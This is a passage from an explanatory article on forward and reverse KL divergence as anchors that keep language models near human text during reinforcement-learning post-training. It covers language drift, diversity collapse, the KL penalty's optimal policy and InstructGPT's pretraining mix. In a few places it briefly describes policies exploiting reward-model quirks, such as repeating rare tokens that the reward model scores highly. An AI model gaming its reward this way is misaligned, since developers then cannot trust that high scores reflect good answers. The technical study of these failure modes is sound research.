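# Forward and reverse KL divergence as anchors for language models trained by reinforcement

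## Two anchors and two directions of KL divergence

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of human text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to give more useful answers. Much of that work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring function grades them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. This tends to move the model away from the way people write, so developers usually add a term to the training objective, called an anchor, that keeps the model near human language or near its own earlier state. Most anchors use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The measure is not symmetric, so developers can apply it in two directions. Researchers disagree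 about which direction better protects a model's language and variety, and some doubt that direction is what matters.

### Training on a reward, and what goes wrong

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the model assigns a probability, at each position in a text, to every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model generates an answer by drawing one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with text y.

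The grade, or reward, usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, imitates human judgements of quality. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final answer is right. Either way, only what the grader scores can shape the result. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a reward on the final answer alone puts no pressure on the wording of the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

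Some of the resulting faults are crude. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters among the signs that a training run has gone "off the rails". Lambert also explains that a policy may learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model scores them highly. Other faults are harder to spot. Sullivan and Koller show a small model, trained by RLVR on school mathematics, that confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They also quote an example of the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". In extreme cases, models write reasoning that no human reader can follow.

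This kind of movement away from human usage is called language drift. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes different kinds of drift, using a game in which a speaker model describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the right one.

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency or grammar, as when a speaker trained without an anchor produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word.
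- **Semantic drift** is a change in what words literally refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the speaker takes a message to convey and what a human listener would understand by it.

The last of these can occur in flawless English. In one round, the speaker model wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the listener model chose correctly because training the two models together had given the sentence an additional meaning.

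A policy can also keep writing good English but lose variety. This is usually called diversity collapse, where a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers, and its apparent severity depends on the measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen answers to each prompt and compared them in several ways. Lexical diversity counts distinct sequences of words. Semantic diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings, and logical diversity is based on a classifier that predicts whether answers follow from or contradict one another. The Vendi score converts the semantic similarities into an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all sixteen are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

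These measures can move in opposite directions. On prompts for short stories, the lexical score of one post-trained version of the open model Olmo 3 rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the wording became more varied as the stories became more alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which tabulates earlier studies, records a similar split in work by Guo and colleagues on instruction tuning. It also records the opposite pattern in work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models wrote code with less lexical variety but more variety among the programs that worked, mainly because more programs worked. The claim that training "reduced diversity" is therefore ambiguous unless the type of diversity is specified.

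When answers can be checked, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. The base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, but its pass@16 was at least 94%. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, which means the policy becomes more reliable on some problems but loses its occasional successes on others. Pass@k is only an indirect sign of variety, because a model that solved every problem by the same method each time would still score 100%.

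### The two anchors

The more common anchor is a penalty. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers store a frozen copy of the model, the reference model π_ref. Training then maximises

average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π || π_ref),

where the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. The computation is simple. The policy writes an answer y, the computer works out the log-probability of y under both models, and the difference log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) is a one-sample estimate of the divergence. If the policy is a thousand times likelier than the reference model to write a certain answer, the difference is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and that answer loses 6.9β of its reward. Lambert calls this the most popular form of regularisation, found in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

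The other anchor continues ordinary language-model training alongside the reward. At each step the computer also takes a batch of human text and adjusts the model to predict it better, which adds a term

γ × average of log π(text), over human texts

to the objective, with its own weight γ. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, included such a term because reward training had made the model worse at standard language tasks. Developers do not have to choose between the two anchors, and the general formula that Lambert gives for this approach contains both.

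### Entropy, cross-entropy and the two directions

We need three quantities to compare the anchors. Let p be a fixed distribution over texts, such as the distribution of human writing, and let π be the policy. The surprise of a text with probability P is −log P, so improbable texts have high surprise. Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Entropy is the average surprise of texts from p when p itself supplies the probabilities:

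H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the same texts when the policy supplies the probabilities:

CE(p, π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y).

The policy can never do better on average than p does on its own texts, and the excess is the forward KL divergence:

KL(p || π) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log π(y)].

Exchanging the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π || p) = Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log p(y)].

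Both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over texts from p, while reverse KL averages over texts from the policy.

Suppose people finish a certain sentence with each of two words half the time, and a model gives those words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of the human choice is 0.693 nats and the cross-entropy is 1.204, so forward KL, their difference, is 0.511. Reverse KL is 0.368.

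The loss in supervised training is the average of −log π over human texts, which is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting log p inside the sum gives

CE(p, π) = H(p) + KL(p || π).

The entropy H(p) depends only on the human text, so it stays constant as the model changes. If training lowers the supervised loss by 0.2 nats, forward KL also falls by 0.2 nats. The two have the same gradient and are minimized by the same model, so a supervised anchor is a forward KL anchor in this sense. However, a training corpus is only a finite sample, and Aboulalaâ distinguishes its distribution from the unknown distribution of the language behind it. The loss measures the model's fit to the corpus exactly but its fit to the language only approximately. Also, because nobody knows the entropy of human language, a developer can use the loss to track changes in forward KL but not to determine its absolute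 size.

From here on, forward KL has the fixed distribution as its first argument, and reverse KL has the policy being trained. This follows the convention in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026). Other writers call these inclusive and exclusive KL, or assign letters to the distributions differently. Lambert uses P for the model in training in one part of a chapter and for the target in another. The fixed distribution also varies. In *CPGD* (2025), a method for stabilising reinforcement learning, "forward KL" is the divergence from the policy as it stood before the latest update, which has little to do with human text. Readers comparing papers have to check which distribution is in training and what the other one is.

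### What each direction penalises

A larger change shows the difference between the directions more plainly. Suppose that reinforcement learning leads a policy to put 10% of its probability on strings that the reference distribution would almost never produce, say with a total probability of 10⁻¹². These might be strings of repeated rare tokens. Everything else keeps its relative frequency, so each normal text is now 0.9 times as probable as before. Then

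forward KL ≈ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats,

reverse KL ≈ 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) ≈ −0.095 + 2.533 ≈ 2.44 nats.

Now suppose instead that the policy stops using a form of answer that had 10% probability under the reference. Its probability falls to 10⁻¹², and the remaining forms share the lost probability. The calculation is the same with the two distributions exchanged, so the forward and reverse KL values swap.

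| Change in the policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Adds strings the reference almost never produces (10% of output) | 0.105 | 2.44 |
| Drops a form that held 10% of the reference probability | 2.44 | 0.105 |

The two measures differ because they average over different texts. A corpus drawn from the reference distribution would contain one of the strange strings about once in a trillion texts, so the supervised loss reflects only a slight drop in the probability of ordinary texts. The resulting increase of 0.105 nats is about 0.0002 per token over a 500-token answer. The policy's own answers contain a strange string one time in ten, so a penalty computed on them includes those strings' log-ratios of about 25. In the other case, the policy almost never writes the dropped form, so its own answers provide almost no evidence that the form is missing, although one human text in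 ten still uses it.

Amos gives the gradient of each divergence with respect to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gradient of forward KL is π − p, while the gradient of reverse KL for each item is proportional to the policy's probability for that item. In the example, if we treat the 10% as a single item, forward KL pushes against the strange strings with a strength of 0.1 and reverse KL with a strength of about 2.3. For the dropped form, forward KL pushes to restore it, again with a strength of 0.1, and reverse KL with a strength of about 10⁻¹¹. Forward KL therefore also acts against strange output, though more weakly, because raising the probability of human texts lowers the probability of everything else. Reverse KL can only slow the loss of a form while it is happening, and does practically nothing to restore the form once the policy has dropped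 it.

The direction of the divergence matters little for small changes. If the fixed distribution gives two words 0.50 each and the policy gives them 0.51 and 0.49, both divergences are 0.0002 nats. *CPGD* accordingly treats the two directions as nearly interchangeable for limiting the size of a single update. The two divergences differ noticeably when the probabilities differ by large factors, as they can after a long run of reinforcement learning.

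Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average, over prompts, of KL(human language || model), which is forward KL with human language as the fixed distribution. Nobody can compute this because the distribution of human language is unknown, so they use it in proofs and use a substitute in their experiments. By this definition, a model that wrote gibberish a tenth of the time and otherwise wrote like a person would have drifted by only 0.105 nats. The definition measures how far a model has lost human ways of writing, and is fairly insensitive to inhuman ones it has added.

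### Covering and seeking

Textbooks usually describe forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking (a mode is a peak of a distribution). Summaries often omit that this distinction applies when the model cannot fit the fixed distribution exactly, so that reducing some errors increases others.

A standard illustration is to fit one bell curve to a distribution with two separate humps, which are themselves bell curves of equal weight, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Minimising forward KL gives a wide curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It covers both humps, but it puts a quarter of its probability between −1 and +1, where the original has about 2%. Minimising reverse KL gives a narrow curve close to one hump and ignores the other, leaving a reverse KL of about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model could take any shape, minimising either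 direction would reproduce the original distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested both a bell curve and a flexible model, and found this contrast with the bell curve, but a good fit to the whole distribution in either direction with the flexible model.

Whether a language model meets the condition depends on what it has to fit. Aboulalaâ holds that the true distribution of a language generally lies outside what any such model can represent, which would allow covering behaviour in a supervised anchor. The policy in reinforcement learning, by contrast, begins as a copy of the reference model and can match it perfectly, with a divergence of zero, so the penalty alone gives no reason to settle on one mode. The reward moves the policy away from the reference, and the outcome then depends on which policy is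 optimal for reward and penalty together, which the term "mode-seeking" does not determine.

### Four differences in one comparison

In their usual forms, a supervised anchor and a reverse KL penalty differ in at least four respects, not only in the direction of KL divergence.

| | Supervised anchor | Reverse KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | forward | reverse |
| Standard of comparison | human text | frozen reference model |
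| Source of the samples | people | the policy |
| Place in training | a separate loss | usually a deduction from the reward |

Each of these can vary somewhat independently of the rest. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) illustrates this for the first two rows. It computes forward KL from the frozen model, without human text, and compares it with reverse KL against the same model. Reverse KL did better on mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, which the paper attributes to forward KL keeping the outputs more random than is useful for mathematics. Because both directions used the same anchor, the comparison doesn't test human text as an anchor. The choice of anchor also matters, because a frozen model keeps whatever oddities it had before reinforcement learning began, and a corpus of general documents may contain nothing that resembles the task the policy is rewarded for.

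The source of the samples follows more closely from the direction, but not completely. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that an unbiased gradient of forward KL needs texts from the reference model, and it uses forward KL because its training data was a fixed set of texts that the reference model had already written. Reverse KL needs texts from the policy, or a correction that reweights texts from elsewhere. But direction and source can be separated, because at any single position in a text, a computer can calculate either divergence exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary, whether the preceding words came from a person or from the policy. Amos describes this arrangement in distillation, where developers train a student model to match a teacher and can combine forward or reverse KL with contexts from data or from the student's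 own writing. A developer can thus apply forward KL on-policy, meaning on text generated by the current policy.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes two ways to apply the KL penalty. The older practice includes the KL estimate in the reward, so an answer with a large log-ratio scores lower and its probability falls. The later practice, which came in with the algorithm GRPO, adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly on answers the policy has already written. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) explains why the later method can give a biased gradient. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, so a change in the parameters alters both which answers the policy writes and the value of the formula on each of them. Differentiating the formula on a fixed batch leaves out the first effect. A supervised loss on human text does not have this problem because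 the corpus does not change with the policy.

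## The case for penalising reverse KL

People who favour the reverse KL penalty start from the fact that the reference model already writes fluent and varied text before reinforcement learning begins, while the reward measures only part of what makes an answer good. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. It also keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score validly. Finally, in their writing tasks, human raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the penalty was needed to keep it coherent and on topic.

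### How the penalty enters the reward

For a single prompt, the penalised objective introduced earlier is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and E is an average over answers that the policy writes. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y) = Σ_t log π(y_t | y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the prompt and all tokens before position t. The reference model's log-probability splits in the same way, so a single answer loses

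β Σ_t [log π(y_t | y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

of its reward. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the objective in this form. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model usually scores an answer once, at the end, whereas the penalty falls on every token. The training signal therefore shows which words moved the policy away from the reference.

If the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, the log-ratios are 1.386, 0 and −0.223. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.139 from the reward for the first token and nothing for the second, and adds 0.022 for the third, so a reward of 1 falls to about 0.884. The penalty on a single token can be negative, but the average penalty at any position, over all the tokens the policy might choose there, is never negative.

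### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution. Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The expression under π(y) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), produces one:

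π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference distribution with each text reweighted by an exponential of its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert points out that in the last line the whole objective, including the penalty, is a reverse KL divergence measured against π* instead of the reference model.

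*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting a derivative to zero. This derivation shows that at the optimum every text has the same reward after the penalty, so the policy gains nothing by moving probability from one text to another. Suppose the reference gives texts A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β is 0.5. The optimal probabilities are about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. B is still three times as likely as C, and each text has a penalised reward of 0.634.

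Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with this optimum, using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policies fell well short of the optimum, but further training closed most of the gap.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence about each text, and π* is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy closest to that posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

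The Bayesian reading is most literal when the reward is the log of a probability. Let R(y) be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and take two texts that the reference model finds equally likely, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being inoffensive. With β = 1, the posterior splits probability between them 0.75 to 0.25, the same split as conditioning the reference model on "this text is inoffensive". With β = 0.5, the evidence counts twice, and the split becomes 0.9 to 0.1. With β = 2, it counts half, and the split is about 0.63 to 0.37. A smaller β therefore lets the reward override the prior more strongly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a weak penalty as treating the reward as nearly certain truth and a strong one as making only a modest update.

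Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible text. The argument supports having a target distribution more strongly than it supports choosing reverse KL over forward KL. Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL and gets comparable results. They also concede that their account gives little help in choosing β.

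### Why a likelihood reward is not enough

A developer might try to get the same protection more simply, by rewarding the policy for text that a language model finds probable. Splitting the penalty shows what this leaves out:

−KL(π || π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y)] + H(π).

The first part is the likelihood reward, and the second is the policy's entropy. Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

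| Policy's probability for A | Average likelihood reward | Entropy | Sum (−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.551 | 0.325 | −0.226 |
| 1.0 | −0.511 | 0 | −0.511 |

The likelihood reward alone is highest when the policy always writes A. Adding the entropy makes the original 60:40 split the best choice. This difference remains after adding a task reward, because without an entropy term the average reward is still highest when the policy always writes the single best-scoring text, unless several texts tie. A high probability under the language model doesn't guarantee that this text is good, since Korbak and colleagues note that a model's most probable output is frequently of poor quality.

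Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Sequence Tutor* when training networks to write melodies. One version added the log-probability under the original network to a reward for following rules of music theory. It learned a deterministic policy, so to get varied melodies they had to convert its scores for each possible note back into probabilities after training. Another version used the full KL penalty, which includes the entropy term, so its optimal policy was stochastic.

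Using only the entropy half of the penalty, without a reference model, has a different weakness. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested this approach on summaries of Reddit posts, and points out that a policy can raise its entropy trivially by writing longer responses.

### What the penalty does well

The penalty acts on the policy's own output, including mistakes that no human text contains. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) valued this because their reward model had learned from a limited range of summaries and might misjudge very different ones. Computing the penalty also requires no human text, since the reference model can score whatever the policy writes on any prompt.

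Long stretches of nonsense incur a large penalty because the log-ratios of their tokens add up. If each of 200 tokens is a hundred times likelier under the policy than under the reference model, the log-ratios total about 921. With β = 0.05, the answer loses 46 units of reward, far more than the maximum of 1 for a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.001, it loses only 0.92, so a reward of 1 would still outweigh the penalty. The protection therefore depends heavily on β, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range in RLHF.

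Ziegler and colleagues found that policies allowed to move further from the reference earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Whether the penalty works better than stopping early is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* states that explicit penalties often change little compared with ending training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, a penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true quality of the answers.

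### The objection about dropped forms

The main objection is that reverse KL penalises dropped forms only lightly, by 0.105 nats in the earlier example. Defenders can reply that the exact optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference model allows, because the factor exp(R(y)/β) is positive for any finite reward. Two phrasings with the same reward also keep their relative frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the converse, that a text with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

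This reply is correct about the formula, but "some probability" can be a tiny amount. With β = 0.05, a text that scores 1 point lower than another becomes about 485 million times less probable relative to it. Training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the optimum, a small β drives the network towards a few valid answers.

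*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes a case where the objection matters in practice. A model may answer a question or abstain, and wrong answers lose points. If the reference model abstains a tenth of the time, a policy that always abstains has a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the penalty is 0.115 at β = 0.05. Forward KL would be infinite. The paper calculates that, for typical weights and realistic settings, always abstaining scores better than the original policy when that policy's answers lose points on average. It concludes that "the direction of the KL is load-bearing" (it calls the two directions by the opposite names). The reward causes the collapse by favouring abstention, and the reverse KL penalty is too small to prevent it.

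### Use of the penalty since 2016

Jaques and colleagues took the reverse KL penalty from control theory and applied it to small networks that generated music and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues then used it on the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they chose a target, such as 10 nats for cheerful text, and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2% per update to reach it. Stiennon and colleagues later penalised divergence from a model trained on human-written summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The penalty was only one part of their method, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

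RLHF implementations now usually give the penalty a small constant β, but many RLVR recipes from 2025 and 2026 omit it. Lambert says this is partly because a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, says that its team removed the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Sharing is Caring* (2025) also reports more efficient training without it. *LORE* (2025), on a model for judging search results, argues that after enough supervised training the penalty mainly limits exploration. In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the reason was that the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. The developers of *Magistral* (2025) tried a penalty against a moving average of the policy's past weights, but found it simpler to adjust the limit on how much each update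 could raise a token's probability.

Several direct comparisons show that dropping the penalty can hurt performance. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty and led at most steps on a visual mathematics test, but its performance later declined. The penalised model kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes a small Gemma model learning to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. A second run used β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had stalled. These results favour a penalty early in training, or a weak one, more than a constant, strong one.

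*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in its training objective, but the developers vary the penalty's strength by domain and report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Lambert says that the penalty is disappearing for agents that use tools over many turns. In *Tmax* (2026), his team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward for terminal-using agents, and they chose β = 0.

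Such recipes still control the policy's movement, but they measure it against a recent copy of the policy instead of the original model. The main instability in long agent runs comes from a gap between the policy in training and the slightly different copy that generated the answers. *Tmax* therefore excludes tokens from the update when the two copies' probabilities differ too much. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an explicit KL penalty against a recent copy, and found that removing it made GRPO collapse when rewards were rare. Neither technique keeps a model near its original language, because the copy changes along with the policy. *GLM-5* addresses style separately, by adding responses from human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors" in the training stage for general conversation, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose.

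## The case for supervised likelihood on human text

Supporters of the supervised anchor first point out that the reverse KL penalty is weak on forms the policy has stopped using. A human corpus still supplies examples of those forms.

### The combined loss

In reinforcement learning the task loss, L_task, is the average reward with its sign reversed. The combined loss is

L(π) = L_task(π) + α CE(p, π),

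where p is the distribution of the human data and α is the weight of the anchor. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, write it in this form. Its gradient is

∇L = −E_{y∼π}[R(y) ∇ log π(y)] − α E_{y∼p}[∇ log π(y)].

The first average is over the policy's own answers and the second is over human texts. Training raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, and of each human text in proportion to α. A human text is therefore treated as an answer with a fixed reward of α, even if the policy would never have generated it.

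To see what this does for rare forms, consider a single choice between several forms of answer. The upward pressure on the logit of form i is

π_i (R_i − R̄) + α (p_i − π_i),

where R̄ is the policy's average reward. If the form scores badly, the first part is negative, but it shrinks towards zero as the policy uses the form less. The second part grows towards αp_i. At some point the two balance, and the form survives.

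Suppose that people use a form 10% of the time, that it receives a reward of 0 while everything else receives 1, and that α is 0.05. With the supervised anchor, the optimal policy uses the form in about 0.5% of its answers. With a reverse KL penalty of the same weight, and a reference model that also uses the form 10% of the time, the optimal share is about two in ten billion. The supervised anchor therefore keeps the form in use, though at about a twentieth of its frequency in human text.

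The cross-entropy penalty for dropping a form also has no upper limit. If 1% of human texts use the form, its contribution to the cross-entropy rises by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023 nats, each time the policy makes it ten times rarer. Under reverse KL, the penalty for removing the form completely is at most −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats. Sullivan and Koller prove a related result, that supervised training keeps language drift below a fixed bound while a reward for correct answers does not.

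How much of a behaviour survives depends on its share of the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has an old behaviour and learns a new one. Under forward KL, training on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fraction λ of the training examples show the old behaviour, its share at the optimum is exactly λ.

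### Supervised self-play

Researchers used this combination in small communicating agents before applying it to large language models. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) named it supervised self-play in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. A speaker and a listener play a game and learn from their joint score during self-play, and they imitate expert messages during the supervised updates.

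In one of the two games, the speaker described an object with six properties, and the expert messages were in an artificial language with a separate word for each value of each property. In the other, the speaker described a photograph so that the listener could pick it out from nine others, and the expert messages were English captions from two public image collections.

Lowe and colleagues think of supervised and self-play updates as two constraints on the language, which has to agree with the expert examples and work in the game. In the photograph game, agents that alternated between the updates understood an expert speaker better than agents with supervised training alone. Their performance with the expert usually fell after a round of self-play, then rose again after the next supervised round. Agents that finished supervised learning before starting self-play did much worse. This supports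 keeping the human data in training throughout, although Lu and colleagues found that the method can still collapse late in a run.

### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI applied the same idea at a much larger scale to train InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that reward training improved the model's answers to customers' prompts but lowered its scores on standard tests of reading, common sense and translation. They call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models.

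Their remedy was to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

The first average covers the policy's answers y to customers' prompts x, and the second covers documents z from GPT-3's pretraining data. Here r is the reward model's score, and π_SFT is a model trained on human demonstrations. The weights were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for each answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

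The results for the largest model, without worked examples in the prompt, were as follows.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward training without the mix | Reward training with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy) | 78.1% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

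The mix restored most of the lost performance on two of the tests and more than restored it on HellaSwag, but it helped little on DROP. Human ratings of the model's answers hardly changed. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a small model for twice as long, its scores on the two reading tests fell slightly below GPT-3's again.

Their results also contain some evidence about variety. One test of social bias measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she". The average entropy was 0.735 bits for the largest GPT-3, 0.618 after reward training and 0.737 with the mix. A second such test gave 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. The mix restored the original spread almost exactly, but these tests compare only two fixed sentences, so they measure something much narrower than variety in free writing. When the prompt asked for respectful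 answers, the mix restored only part of the lost entropy on the first test and lowered it further on the second, from 0.270 to 0.243.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining mix. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without the mix, they measured the penalty against the original GPT-3 and raised β to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover fully. With the mix, a γ of 20 or more was enough to restore them. This is strong evidence that the two anchors aren't interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the mix also added new text and a different source of samples.

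More recently, *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, added a supervised loss of this type during reinforcement learning. The loss was applied to hand-selected, high-quality examples so that the model would not forget them. This keeps the model near those examples, which is a narrower aim than keeping it near human writing in general.

### Preference losses and reasoning models

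Developers can add the same term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and falls as this ratio rises. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3, the loss improves, even though the policy is now less likely to produce the preferred answer. Adding −α log π(preferred answer) to the loss penalises that fall. This term uses the preferred answers as data, and a model may well have generated them. For InstructGPT's preference data, for instance, people ranked model outputs.

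Many reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 also combine a supervised loss with a reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) surveys these methods. CHORD moves from supervised learning to reinforcement learning on a fixed schedule. AMFT learns the balance between the two during training, while SRFT and RED set it according to the model's uncertainty. BRIDGE confines the supervised updates to a small set of added parameters. Other methods apply the supervised loss only to problems that the policy cannot solve.

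These methods have a different purpose from InstructGPT's. On hard problems, a policy rarely finds a correct solution, so it usually has no reward to learn from. A worked solution gives it something to imitate. The data are also usually not written by humans. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that had all used the same 46,000 mathematics problems, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The supervised part of these methods' loss approximates forward KL from DeepSeek-R1, so it moves the policy towards that model's way of writing.

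Limozin and colleagues also question how much the mixing helps. Software errors had weakened the supervised baselines in several earlier papers, in one case because the optimiser used only the first part of each batch. After correcting these errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions and then with reinforcement learning. It averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. SRFT was ahead on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. With a Llama model, the two-stage procedure scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. These tests measure problem solving, so they don't show whether a supervised loss during reinforcement learning would have kept the models' language closer to human usage.

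### Human text and the reference model's own text

Researchers use "forward KL" for two kinds of anchor that can have quite different effects:

KL(p_human || π), which training on human text approximates, and

KL(π_ref || π), which training on samples from the frozen reference model approximates.

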